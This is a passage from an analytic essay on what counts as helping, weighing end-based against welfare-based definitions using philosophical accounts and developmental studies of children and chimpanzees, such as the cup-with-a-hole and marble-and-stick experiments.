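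The case also shows how much the definition depends on what counts as trying. In the later paper, Troquard explains A_b γ as an outside observer's judgement that b is trying to bring about γ. If the observer is the truck driver, the jogger counts as having tried to push his car off the cliff, and the driver successfully helped him. The definition avoids this result only if the observer can tell stretching from pushing, which depends on what the jogger was actually doing.

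### Two meanings of "paternalism"

Bottazzi and Troquard appear to contradict themselves about unwanted help. When they argue against the acceptance condition, they describe paternalistic help as a common form of real help. They cite an experiment in which three-year-olds ignored requests that would not have served the adult's ultimate goal. Later they call paternalism "a limiting factor to the meaningfulness of help" and say it occurs when the helper does not properly build on the recipient's attempt.

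The two passages are compatible if they concern different acts. When the children corrected the adult's request, the adult was still trying to achieve something, so the formula can apply with that ultimate goal as γ. Similarly, if Mara is well prepared and trying to stay awake, the friend who sends her to bed may hinder her in that but help her pass the exam, which she is also trying to do. The later remark fits cases where someone overrides a want, as when the friend pours Mara's drink away to protect her heart. She may want to stay healthy, but she isn't acting on that want at that moment, so on this definition he hasn't helped her. A looser end-based view could still count this as help by appealing to her background wish to stay alive.

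### Helping inside a shared project

Salice and Satne (2020), in *Helping Others in Interaction*, start from a definition from the study of joint action, on which someone helps when they contribute to the recipient's goal and predict that this will benefit the recipient. The requirement to predict a benefit looks like a concession to the welfare-based view, but it is hard to say what it adds. They mostly write as if the benefit is just getting closer to the goal, in which case the requirement adds very little. If they mean a gain in welfare, the definition has odd results. A friend who knows about Mara's heart and expects the third can to do her nothing but harm would not be helping her stay awake by handing it to her, while a friend who knows nothing about her heart would be.

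Salice and Satne are mainly interested in how help differs when the two people are already doing something together. Suppose two philosophers, Alba and Simon, have agreed to write a paper together, and Simon gets stuck on his half. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, holds that sharing an intention like this puts each person under rational pressure to help the other, because each intends that they *both* play their part. Salice and Satne accept this but point out that Alba need not have any intention about Simon's goal. She fixes his argument because she wants the paper finished, and it won't be otherwise. She knows that this helps him, much as someone making mayonnaise knows that it will mess up the kitchen. Salice and Satne call this indirect help.

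Salice and Satne contrast this with a village that decides to build a bridge. Alba, who doesn't particularly want a bridge, is to list the materials, and Simon is to find suppliers. Salice and Satne argue that when Simon runs into trouble, Alba has to treat his problem as "ours", so in intending to solve it she intends to help him, without needing an extra motive such as kindness. They call this direct help. Their argument depends on the premise that anyone who intends a whole thereby intends its parts. That is doubtful, because Alba could also get the bridge built by giving Simon's job to someone more competent, which wouldn't help Simon find suppliers.

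The case of the unfinished paper counts against Tuomela's requirement that the helper intend to contribute to the recipient's goal. If Alba rewrites Simon's argument purely to get her paper out, she has still helped him write it. The bridge case is consistent with that requirement, but it shows how little a recipient has to care about an end to be helped with it. If a neighbour helps Alba finish her list of materials, he helps her with something she is trying to do only because the village gave her the job. It seems to be enough that she is trying to do it, regardless of what she would have chosen for herself.

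### People who are trying nothing

Trying may be enough, but it doesn't seem necessary. In their introduction, Bottazzi and Troquard include resuscitating someone who has had a heart attack among several ordinary examples of helping. A person whose heart has stopped is not trying to do anything, so A_b γ is false for every γ. By their own definition, then, nobody can successfully help that person.

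They could reply that the formula only analyses helping someone *to do* something. That would defend the formula successfully, but it would give up the end-based view, which is about all helping of people. They could also broaden what counts as trying. Their account of agency draws on the idea that living things steer themselves towards certain results without intending to, and in that sense a failing body might be "trying" to keep going. But they say explicitly that trying involves volition, and without that restriction weeds would count as trying to grow.

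The more promising repair is to replace "trying" with "wanting". The heart-attack patient presumably wanted to live, and still does in the sense that people still want things while asleep. Salice and Satne's notion of a goal is already this broad, since it includes any "desired result". A neighbour who closes a sleeping man's windows before a storm then also counts as helping him, which sounds right.

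The change has drawbacks. It would mean that the striker who scores helps the fan in the stands, whom the original definition excluded because the fan isn't trying to win the match. Wants also conflict far more often than attempts do. The gambler who asks for a loan wants the money, but he also wants to keep his house and be rid of the habit, so both lending to him and refusing him would count as help. That may be acceptable if help is always relative to some end, but then we can't use the definition to decide whether lending or refusing would help *him*.

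The widened definition also has a technical difficulty. In Bottazzi and Troquard's logic, posting a letter does not by itself count as bringing it about that the letter is posted or burnt. For the same reason, restarting a stranger's heart does not by itself count as bringing it about that *if the stranger wants to live*, he lives. A paramedic who would have done the same for a patient who wanted to die may therefore fail the definition, although she has surely helped the stranger. The definition also doesn't cover helping people who have no relevant want, such as a newborn baby.

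A defender could handle the case of the fan by counting only what people want for their own sake, as Barrett does in defining welfare. But someone trying to get a stranger cured wants the cure for the stranger's sake, and a doctor who joins in certainly helps with that. To keep both verdicts, the defender would have to say that helping someone means either furthering what they are trying to do, whatever their reason, or getting them something they want for their own sake, which is very close to the two-sense view.

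## Helping as lowering the cost or raising the reward of another's action

Unlike Bottazzi and Troquard's formula, a definition of helping from cognitive science covers making a goal easier to reach. In *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023) define helping as an action whose goal is to increase the utility of another agent's action. Utility is the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of getting there. They offer this as an account of the ordinary adult concept, then ask whether infants share it.

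### Fetching a parcel

Suppose someone wants to collect a parcel from a depot across town. The parcel is worth 10 to them and cycling there costs them 7 in time and effort, so the utility of the trip is 10 − 7 = 3. A friend driving past the depot makes a detour, at a cost of 2, to leave the parcel at the corner shop. Collecting it now costs the recipient only 1, so the utility rises by 6 to 10 − 1 = 9. The friend could instead have raised the reward to 12, perhaps by getting the depot to add a missing part to the parcel.

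Onlookers can usually judge costs more easily than rewards. A long ride plainly takes more effort than a short one, but having more of something good isn't always better. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues point out that two phones are no better than one for someone who needs to make a call.

The helper also has a utility, which depends on the recipient's. If the friend values each unit of the recipient's gain at *w* units of their own, the detour is worth making when 6*w* is greater than 2, so *w* must be more than a third. An onlooker who sees the friend help can use the same calculation to infer how much the friend cares. If the friend had given up 12 units to save the recipient 6, *w* would have to be more than 2, and the onlooker could infer that the friend cares a great deal about the recipient. The helper's reward doesn't have to be altruistic, since it may come from a favour returned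 later or a better reputation.

The account also works for small contributions, which were a problem for the earlier formula. If ten flashcards raise Mara's chance of passing from 50% to 55%, and passing is worth 10 to her, they add 0.5 to her expected reward. On this account, the flashcards help her a little, which seems right.

So far this is an end-based account. The reward comes from a goal the recipient is pursuing, and the cost is that of pursuing it. Neither depends on whether the parcel will do the recipient any good, so the action could still count as help if the parcel were full of cigarettes.

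### What adults see in a maze

In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues turned the idea into a computer model and compared it with people's judgements. Twenty adults watched 96 clips cut from 24 short animations. In each animation, a large agent and a small one moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree, and half the animations also had a boulder. The large agent could push the boulder and the small agent. The small agent could push nothing, and about 40% of its moves failed. After each clip, participants said whether the large agent's goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it.

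In the model, a helper's reward is the small agent's expected reward multiplied by a positive number, minus the cost of the helper's own moves. The multiplier is negative for a hinderer. The model computes which moves would make sense for each of the four goals, then infers the most likely goal from the observed moves. Ullman and colleagues call this inverse planning. They compared it with a model that did not represent plans and used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the two agents, weighted to fit the participants' answers.

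| Goal of the large agent | Correlation with human judgements: inverse planning | Correlation with human judgements: visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cues were enough to tell which object the large agent wanted and that it was doing something social, but often not whether it was helping or hindering. The cue-based model also transferred poorly. After training on scenes without a boulder, its correlation with people's judgements of the boulder scenes was only 0.42. This makes sense if people judge help by its effect on what the other agent is trying to do, because pushing someone, clearing a path and stepping aside can all help but look very different.

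The inverse-planning model's judgments differed from people's on some early clips. In one, the small agent is already close to the flower when the large agent comes up from below, pushes it one step nearer and wanders off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. In the model it was not, because the small agent hardly needed the push and the large one could have saved its effort. People may see help in a much smaller gain than the model requires. Ullman and colleagues also acknowledge that people often help others towards goals those others will probably never reach, although a helper in their model would have no reason to.

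He, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied actions that could be read either as helping or as going after an object for oneself. According to a review by Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues, adults were most likely to see help when the action was an inefficient way for the agent to approach the object and also lowered the other agent's costs. The inefficiency makes a selfish goal unlikely, and the lower costs make helping a better explanation.

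In both studies the researchers provided the descriptions. Ullman's participants had to choose among four goals, one of which was "help", and He's participants rated how much an event looked like "social interaction" or "helping". As the reviewers note, this limits what the answers show about how people would describe such scenes unprompted. A more serious limitation, for anyone choosing between the end-based and welfare-based views, is that nothing is good or bad for the small agent except reaching the flower or the tree. People who think helping means furthering ends would therefore give the same answers as people who think it means doing good. To separate the two views, an experimenter would need a case where reaching the goal harms the agent, such as a poisoned flower.

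The definition also concerns the helper's goal, so it doesn't cover the footballer who deflects a shot into the net by accident, or people who mean to help and fail. Wu and colleagues tested how much judgments of responsibility depend on the difference an agent makes as well as on its intention. In their animations, a red agent has limited time to reach a star, and a blue agent can move boxes into or out of its way. Participants' ratings of blue's responsibility for the outcome reflected both what blue intended and whether red would have done equally well without it. In the first experiment, a model using both factors correlated with the ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.90 for intention alone and 0.68 for the difference made alone. In the second, where blue could deceive red about its intentions, the correlations were 0.92, 0.83 and 0.86 respectively.

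These results suggest that people care about more than good intentions. But participants rated responsibility and never said whether blue had helped. The comparison was also about whether red would have reached the star, not how much effort blue saved it, so the experiments don't test the claim that making a task easier is enough to count as helping.

### Two simpler concepts

A typical experiment with infants uses puppets. A lion struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and a dog opens it. On the utility account, an observer has to see that the dog wants to make things easier for the lion. To do this, the observer must compare how much effort the lion needs with and without the dog, and understand that one agent's goal can be about another's. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues suggest that infants may not need all of this reasoning.

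Infants might understand helping as enabling, where the dog makes it possible for the lion to get the toy and the only comparison is between failure and success. Or they might understand it as joint action, where the dog and the lion are getting the toy together and should keep their combined costs low. This second view resembles Tuomela's view of helping as lopsided cooperation, except that an infant wouldn't need to know whose goal it was originally.

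The parcel shows where the three concepts come apart. In each row of the table, the recipient ends up spending 1.

| Situation | Increases the recipient's utility? | Enables? | Good joint action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient can't get the parcel alone; friend spends 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient could get it alone for 7; friend spends 2 | Yes | No | Yes, total cost falls from 7 to 3 |
| Recipient could get it alone for 7; friend spends 8 | Yes | No | No, total cost rises from 7 to 9 |

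Most infant studies resemble the first row, so they can't distinguish the concepts. Adults would surely call all three cases help, even if they thought the last friend foolish, which is a problem for using total cost as the test. *Social Intention Recognition Based on Cost-Minimizing Information* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people can recognise a social intention when assisting someone costs less than it would cost that person to act alone. That cue is present in the second row but missing from the third.

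The joint-action concept also leads to some odd predictions that researchers could test. An infant who had only this concept should not be surprised if the dog opened the box and took the toy for itself. The infant should choose at random when offered the dog or the lion to play with. The infant might also overlook help from someone who never looked at the recipient or touched the same object.

In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) showed 64 Hungarian-speaking three-year-olds scenes in which a green cartoon character wanted an apple and two others each moved a rock. One of the two opened a shorter path to the apple. The other's move made no difference in the first scene and blocked the short path in the second. When the experimenter asked who had helped, the children picked the character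 who had shortened the path in 61% of answers for the first scene and 64% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. The green character could already reach the apple by a longer path, so the children were not treating help only as making an unreachable goal reachable.

The effect is small, though. In the first scene, 33 of the 64 children initially said that both characters had helped, and chose one only when the experimenter pressed them. These children may have been counting effort, or anything that did no harm, as help.

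The evidence against joint action is weaker. When the children could move one of two rocks themselves, they were no more likely than chance to move the one blocking the shorter path. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues argue that partners in a joint action should have cleared the shorter path. But they also suggest that three-year-olds may be unable to compare possibilities that haven't happened yet. If that is why the children chose at random, their choices don't show which concept they have.

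### What infants make of helpers

In the experiment that made infant research on this subject famous, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants of six and ten months a character trying to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down, and the infants afterwards tended to reach for the helper. The finding has not held up well. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues list three successful replications and seven failures in their 2023 review, and Lucca and colleagues (2025) also did not find the preference in a large study across many laboratories.

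Even where infants prefer the helper, they may do so for reasons other than its helping. Woo (2023) notes in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* that in many displays the climber looked happy only when it was helped, and the helper imitated the climber's movements more than the hinderer did, so infants might simply like sociable characters. But a child can recognise help without preferring helpers, so the failed replications don't show that infants can't tell helping from hindering.

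Pepe, Woo and colleagues, in *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior* (2025), measured the expectations of infants, who tend to look longer at surprising events. They showed infants of 14 and 15 months one character helping a climber with a boulder and another hindering it. Later, both characters pushed a wall out of someone's way. In the first experiment, 52 infants saw them do this for the original climber, and looked longer when the former hinderer helped. Another 52 saw them do it for a newcomer, and looked about equally long at both. Infants of this age apparently notice who has helped whom, but take it as a sign of how two characters get on, not of a generally helpful nature.

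It is less certain whether they also notice costs. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* reports that 16-month-olds preferred a character who helped someone up a steep hill to one who helped on a shallow hill. But a climber on a steep hill is also more likely to fail, so a child with only the enabling concept might show the same preference. In the 2025 study of the three-year-olds, Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues also tested groups of 24 twelve-month-olds. These infants looked much longer when a character took a needless detour to its own goal. Yet they seemed unsurprised when a helper who had previously cleared the way removed an obstacle that was blocking nothing. They understood efficient action but gave no sign of expecting a helper to make someone else's action more efficient.

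### A scarf on a resisting child

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues say adults learn, among other things, that helping can be paternalistic. Their example is a mother who puts a scarf and hat on a resisting child who is impatient to play in the snow. They say this goes against the child's short-term goals but may promote the child's welfare.

To see what their definition implies, suppose that playing in the snow is worth 10 to the child and getting outside costs 2. The struggle over the scarf adds 3 to the cost, and the itchy wool lowers the reward by 1. Without the scarf, the child would have a painful earache that evening, a loss of 6 on the same scale.

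| | Without the scarf | With the scarf |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of playing | 10 | 9 |
| Cost of getting out to play | 2 | 5 |
| Utility of the child's own action | 8 | 4 |
| Harm from the cold that evening | 6 | 0 |
| Welfare on balance | 2 | 4 |

The mother has cut the utility of the child's own action from 8 to 4, which counts as hindering on this account, but she has also raised the child's welfare from 2 to 4. If she is helping, either the definition is incomplete or "utility" now means the figure in the bottom row.

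The wording makes it easy to move between the utility of an action and the utility of the agent. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues sometimes write of increasing the utility of the recipient's action and sometimes of increasing the recipient's utility, and near the end of the review they describe helping as a costly investment in "a partner's welfare". The 2025 paper says that comforting a distressed person increases their utility by making them feel better, although that person may not be pursuing any goal. The earache can count in the child's utility without counting in the utility of going out to play, unless the child goes out partly to stay well.

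The mother might still fit the original definition. Without a scarf, the child might get cold and come in after ten minutes, reducing the reward of playing to 4. The utility would then be 4 − 2 = 2, and the scarf would double it, so the mother would be serving the child's own goal despite the protests. But this won't work if the cold does no harm until bedtime. The phrase "short-term goals" suggests another reply, that the child also has a longer-term goal of staying healthy. A seven-year-old might have that goal, but a toddler probably doesn't, and the mother would put the scarf on either of them.

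Accepting the wider meaning of "utility" also creates problems. If the third can harms Mara more than passing the exam benefits her, handing it over lowers her utility in this sense, so it would not count even as helping her stay awake. The maze experiments would also be much less relevant, because people could work out the small agent's costs from the length of its path but had no information about what was good for it.

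It seems better to keep the narrow meaning and accept that the account explains only helping someone *do* something. The scarf then needs a different explanation, if it is help at all. Many people would say that the mother was looking after the child and would hesitate to call this "helping", so the example doesn't refute the end-based view by itself. But it does show that a single notion of utility, tied to the recipient's own action, can't cover everything these psychologists count as help.

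Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues also leave out some clearer cases. They say that giving directions to lost tourists and giving money to flood victims are both help, but fall outside the instrumental helping they want to explain. Giving directions would fit the account quite easily, because it shortens the tourists' search. Giving money is harder to fit. It makes many things easier for a family that has lost its home, but the donor needn't know what the family is trying to do, and the family may still be too stunned to be trying to do anything. Setting such cases aside is reasonable in a study of puppets and boxes. But the researchers describe the result as the folk concept of helping, and ordinary speakers use the same word for donating to flood victims as for opening the box.

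## Correcting a request in order to serve the goal behind it

The characters in the mazes and puppet shows don't ask for anything, so onlookers have to work out what would help from what the characters do. People who need help usually ask for it, but sometimes they ask for the wrong thing. In *What you really want*, Anderson and Martin (2023) imagine someone who asks their partner for forks to set the table when dinner is soup. A partner who brings spoons corrects the request to serve the ultimate goal, which is to have the right cutlery for dinner. If helping were literal compliance, meaning doing exactly what people ask, only bringing forks would count as help.

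### Mill's bridge

The classic case, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), involves no request. A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because people are free when they can do what they want, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". Seizing him frustrates his immediate aim of crossing the bridge, but he was presumably crossing to get somewhere, and he won't get there if he drowns. Mill was asking when people may interfere with each other, not what counts as help. Still, whoever stops the man has surely helped him, and he would probably agree once he saw the condition of the bridge.

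Mill adds, however, that if the bridge is only risky, nobody but the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and then let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Suppose he is carrying medicine to his sick daughter and would gladly accept one chance in twenty of falling in. A passer-by who drags him back can't claim to be serving his ends, since he has already weighed them and prefers to cross. Mill treats poisons similarly. The law may require a warning label, because no buyer could want not to know that the bottle is poisonous, but requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would obstruct people with good uses for the poison.

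A correction therefore usually depends on the recipient having missed some fact about the means, such as a rotten plank. If the recipient knows the facts and still wants to go ahead, there may be nothing left to correct, and a helper who steps in anyway may be overriding what the recipient wants.

### A cup with a hole in it

Martin and Olson (2013), in *When kids know better*, put three-year-olds in a similar position to Mill's passer-by. Bottazzi and Troquard cite the experiment as an example of paternalistic help. According to Live Science's *Why 3-Year-Olds Make Good Helpers*, the children first got to know four pairs of objects: an intact cup and one with a hole in the bottom, a working marker and a dried-up one, a real hammer and a squishy toy one, and a real phone and a toy one.

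An adult then told the child what she wanted to do, such as pour some water, and pointed to one of the two objects. She gave no sign of noticing anything wrong with it (Medical Xpress, *Young children may go above and beyond when helping adults*, 2013), so the child had to spot the problem. According to the BPS Research Digest, the 19 children in the first of three experiments handed over the working object in 97.4% of trials when the adult asked for it. When she asked for the faulty one, they handed it over in only 31.6%. In the rest, they gave her the working one instead and often explained why.

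The second and third experiments tested whether children simply prefer things that work. In the second, the adult wanted the objects to throw them in the bin, and the children mostly passed her whatever she asked for, broken or not. In the third, she sometimes wanted an object for an unusual use, such as the cup with the hole to cut a circle in Play-Doh or the toy phone to hold down some papers, and the children gave her those too. They also warned her, without being asked, when she was about to use something that wouldn't work. In all, 58 children took part.

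The controls matter more than the headline figure because they show that children handed over the same faulty cup or left it on the table depending on what the adult meant to do with it. Neither obedience nor a preference for undamaged cups can explain this alone, since obedient children would have handed it over every time and children who only liked undamaged cups would never have done so.

Even so, the children gave the adult a useless object in almost a third of the trials where she asked for one. They may not have thought this was the better way to help. Anderson and Martin note that young children find it hard to ignore someone who is plainly pointing at something, so their own experiment with two-year-olds used a vaguer request. The toddlers learned that a colourful tube played a tune when they dropped a block into it. Some blocks were in a clear container and others in a closed, opaque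 one. A second adult, who had not seen any of this, came in, said she could see a block and asked for "the block" so she could play a song.

When both kinds of block worked, 19 of 20 toddlers gave her one from the clear container, so they had understood which block she meant. When only the hidden blocks worked, 15 of another 20 gave her a hidden one. A third group of 20 also learned that only the hidden blocks played the tune, but met an adult who wanted a block to finish a tower. Nine took a hidden block and 11 a visible one, and 18 of the 20 gave the block to the adult although they could have used the tube themselves. The near-even split is a little puzzling, because the first group had favoured the block the adult could see. Anderson and Martin suggest that the musical blocks had become more attractive, or that the toddlers couldn't keep track of two possible goals.

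### A marble and two sticks

In *Chimpanzees help others with what they want*, Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello (2019) gave children and chimpanzees the same kind of problem. Each of the 40 children, aged three and a half to four, sat across from an adult who had a box on her lap with a marble inside. A long stick could get the marble out, but a short one could not reach it. The child had already used the long stick to win marbles, and could push only one of the two sticks across to the adult.

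Before these trials, a second experimenter asked the adult whether she wanted to get the marble out, and she said yes. When he reminded her that she needed the correct stick, she pointed vaguely at both and said she needed "that one". Then she reached for either the long stick or the short one. The control trials had a bucket for the sticks instead of a marble box, so either stick would do. For half of the children, covers hid most of each stick from the adult, so she saw two ends of about the same length, while the child could still see which stick was longer.

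The table shows how often the helper handed over the long tool. The chimpanzees used straws and a box of juice instead of sticks and a marble.

| Recipient reaches for | Children, long tool needed | Children, not needed | Chimpanzees, long tool needed | Chimpanzees, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tool | 94% | 95% | 66% | 47% |
| Short tool, all trials | 55% | 36% | 49% | 53% |
| Short tool, no covers | 78% | 38% | 63% | 76% |
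| Short tool, with covers | 33% | 35% | 46% | 46% |

When the adult and child could both see the sticks, the children corrected her in 78% of the trials where she needed the long one. They also gave her the long stick in 38% of the trials where it made no difference, so some of the corrections had nothing to do with her goal. The 40-point gap better measures how much her goal mattered to them, and it is large for a comparison within the same 20 children.

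The gap disappeared when the covers were on. This is surprising, because the covers gave the adult a good excuse for her mistake, and Anderson and Martin remark that adults find it easier to refuse someone who obviously lacks a relevant fact. Hepach and colleagues suggest that the children deferred to the adult because they thought she might be able to see something they couldn't. That is possible, but the adults in the other two studies didn't know what the child knew either, and most children corrected them. The covers may just have made it harder to tell what the adult was asking for. Each group had only 20 children, so the difference doesn't support strong conclusions.

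The full title of the paper continues "children help them with what they need", and Hepach and colleagues conclude that children take account of other people's "long-term well-being". The experiment doesn't support claims that broad. At worst, an adult with the short stick would go without a marble. She had just said that she wanted it, so the child who pushed the long stick across was giving her the means to get it.

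The word "need" makes this easy to miss because it has two senses. It can refer to what people must have for their lives to go tolerably well, such as food and sleep. It can also refer to what they must have to achieve a goal, as a burglar needs a crowbar, even though the crowbar may do him nothing but harm. The adult needed the long stick in this second sense, to get the marble. To test whether children would put her welfare first, the researchers would have had to make the marble bad for her, or give her no interest in getting it.

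### Eight chimpanzees

There is some doubt about whether chimpanzees intend to help at all. *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006) reports that three young chimpanzees helped people in some of the ways that 18-month-old children do, though less robustly. Warneken, Hare and colleagues then tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees with a stranger who had lost hold of a stick, varying whether he reached for it and whether he offered a reward (*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, 2007). A later review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, concludes that chimpanzees in such experiments fetch things for others without a reward, even when they have to travel some distance, and that they perform similarly to children.

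Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) are more sceptical in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*. They gave one group of chimpanzees a device that released a box of food to another chimpanzee. For a second group, the same action stopped the other chimpanzee from getting food. Both groups operated the device regardless of its effect on their partners, so some apparent helping may happen only because apes enjoy using the device.

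Hepach and colleagues controlled for this by comparing what the chimpanzees did when the recipient had a use for the long straw and when it had none. Of 22 possible helpers at a research centre in Leipzig, eight remained after some lost interest or wouldn't leave their group, others never worked the apparatus in the test, and two elderly animals died. When a recipient reached for the long straw, these eight gave it in 66% of trials if the juice box was there and 47% if it wasn't. This is reasonable evidence that they were responding to the recipient's situation.

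This isn't evidence that the chimpanzees gave others "what they want" when this differed from what they needed. If they had, they would have handed over the short straw whenever the recipient reached for it. With the juice box present, they gave the short straw in 51% of those trials and the long one in 49%, which is about chance. Without the covers they gave the short straw even less often, in 37% of trials, although that comparison was exploratory. The text of the paper is more careful than its title, and reports that the chimpanzees performed at chance except when the recipient reached for the long straw and needed it. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* (Tomasello, 2023) repeats the stronger claim that the chimpanzees fetched the tool the recipient was reaching for.

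The recipients may not have wanted a particular straw. To steer their reach, the researchers had put food pellets on one side of the apparatus, out of the helper's sight, so a recipient that seemed to be asking for a straw may have been trying to get a pellet. Its juice box also worked with either straw, unlike the box the helpers had trained on. The helpers knew none of this, so it doesn't undermine the test of their motives. But they had to guess the recipient's goal from a box of juice, whereas the adult in the children's version said hers aloud.

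An earlier report from the same laboratory reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Paternalism in chimpanzees* (Benziad, 2014), a master's thesis that Tomasello supervised, describes what seems to be an early stage of the same project, with nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. Most of them corrected the recipient more often when the tool mattered than when it didn't, and Benziad took this as some evidence that chimpanzees respond to what others need. The later paper has a fuller design and should probably carry more weight. Still, a result that changes direction between two reports on eight or nine animals can't support a sharp contrast between the species.

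### Keeping a partner in good shape

The contrast does belong to a larger theory that has other support. Hepach and colleagues propose that early humans found food together and could choose whom to work with. Anyone who depended on a good partner had a reason to keep that partner fit for the next day's foraging. Refusing a request upsets people, but among partners who rely on each other, refusing may do less harm than granting a foolish request. Chimpanzees hunt together too, but more opportunistically, and they don't seem to pick partners this way.

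Tomasello proposes that chimpanzees help in order to make friends. If so, each chimpanzee should want to provide the help itself and to give what the other asks for. A human who needs the partner to be all right can let someone else help. Measurements of pupil size, which indicate arousal, fit this account quite well. Children relax as much when a third person helps someone as when they do it themselves, while chimpanzees relax more when they have done it. In a recent review, *Instrumental helping motivations of children and chimpanzees*, Hepach and Tomasello (2025) accept that the two species often help in very similar ways but argue that their motives differ.

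This is a plausible explanation of why people care whether help works, but the reason a motive evolved can differ from what the motive is directed at. People eat sweet fruit because it tastes good, even if the taste for sugar evolved because sugar kept their ancestors alive. Natural selection could have produced children who care about a partner's welfare or about a partner's goals, since a partner who gets the food, crosses the river and mends the spear will usually be in good shape tomorrow. The evolutionary hypothesis is compatible with both, so it can't show that helping with the marble is about wellbeing.

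### What friends and enemies do with a broken cup

All these experiments measure what helpers do, which is only indirect evidence of what they consider help. Yang and Liberman (2025), in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, asked children directly about helpfulness. They read a story to 502 children aged 3 to 12 at a zoo or science museum. In the story, Taylor has two cups, one with a hole in the bottom. Alex, who doesn't know about the hole, asks for that one. The children predicted which cup Taylor would give, saw what Taylor did, and rated Taylor's action on a scale from very unhelpful to very helpful.

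In the first study, with 145 children, Alex wanted either a drink of water or something to stop a ball from rolling away. The ball was bigger than the hole, so either cup would hold it. When Alex wanted water, 48 of 71 children (68%) expected Taylor to give the sound cup. When Alex wanted to stop the ball, 31 of 74 (42%) did, which is not reliably different from guessing. Children also rated the sound cup as more helpful, especially when Alex wanted water, and the difference in ratings was larger among older children.

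The second study kept the water and varied how Alex and Taylor got on.

| Relationship | Children who expected the sound cup | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates | 77 of 129 | 60% |
| Friends | 64 of 110 | 58% |
| Enemies | 45 of 120 | 38% |

The figure for classmates is just above chance. The figure for friends is almost the same but not reliably above chance, so Yang and Liberman go slightly too far when they say that children expected friends to correct the request. They had thought that children would expect it of friends most of all. One explanation they offer is that a friend might want to please Alex by giving the cup Alex seems to like.

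Most children expected an enemy to give Alex exactly what Alex asked for. Yang and Liberman can't tell whether the children thought Taylor wanted Alex to get wet or just wouldn't go to any trouble. Either way, the children expected someone who didn't much care whether Alex got a drink to do as Alex asked.

Whatever the relationship, children also rated giving the sound cup as more helpful than giving the broken one, by roughly two points on a scale from 0 to 5, and the gap grew with age. These ratings are better evidence about the concept of help than a child's choice of cup, because the children were applying the word "helpful" to someone else's conduct. But they rated friends as somewhat more helpful than classmates for doing the same thing, so some of them may have been rating goodwill. Children who rated giving the sound cup as more helpful may still have considered giving the broken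 one a lesser form of help.

### Why "paternalistic" is misleading

Researchers call this paternalistic helping, a term that suggests a parent who knows best what is good for a child. Yang and Liberman define it more narrowly, as putting the ultimate goal of the person who asks above their verbal request. Hepach and colleagues describe it as interfering for the recipient's good. Martin's *Little helpers*, from Victoria University of Wellington, shifts between these two meanings. It defines paternalistic motivation as overriding a person's immediate desires when these conflict with their long-term best interests, then gives the example of refusing a cigarette to a friend who is trying to quit. But the friend wants to quit, so refusing serves an end the friend already has. Refusing a cigarette to a smoker with no wish to stop would put that person's interests above their wishes.

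Anderson and Martin offer a better distinction, between a subgoal that can't serve the goal it is for, such as getting a pen that has run dry, and a genuine conflict, as when someone wants a thing that will harm them in the long run. In the first case, they suggest, the subgoal shouldn't count as a goal in its own right. This solves a problem for the end-based view. An adult who reaches for the cracked cup does, in a sense, have the end of getting that cup, so a child who gives her the other one seems to frustrate one end and further another. But she wants the cracked cup only for pouring water, and it is no use for that. If she had wanted it for its own sake, because it had been her grandmother's, a child who insisted on giving her the intact cup would not have helped her much.

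So the corrections are evidence against literal compliance but are consistent with the end-based view. They are also consistent with the welfare-based view, since a drink of water or a marble presumably leaves the recipient slightly better off. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* (Martin, Lin and Olson, 2016) came closer to separating these two views. In that study, a recipient asks five-year-olds for chocolate that will make the recipient sick.

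## Instrumental and empathic helping in young children

The adult with the faulty cup was trying to do something. People also help someone who is shivering or in tears, and it is less clear what, if anything, that person is trying to do. Developmental psychologists distinguish instrumental helping, such as handing the adult a cup that works, from empathic helping, such as comforting someone who is crying. Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, note that the recipient in an instrumental task usually shows no distress, and that researchers tend to classify the task differently if she does.

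The distinction between instrumental and empathic helping looks like the contrast between serving a person's ends and doing them good. Instrumental helping appears earlier in childhood, which might suggest that helping is fundamentally about serving a person's ends.

### Ten problems for an 18-month-old

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported the best-known experiment on instrumental helping in *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees*. They tested 24 children aged 18 months on ten problems that an unfamiliar man ran into. Each problem had a control version that looked much the same, except that the man showed no sign of needing anything. These are four of the ten:

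| Problem | Helping version | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | He drops it by accident and reaches for it in vain | He throws it on the floor on purpose |
| Cabinet | He wants to put magazines inside but bumps into the closed doors | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines on top |
| Books | A book slips off the stack he is building | He puts the book down beside the stack |
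| Box | A spoon falls through a small hole and he tries to grab it, unaware of a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

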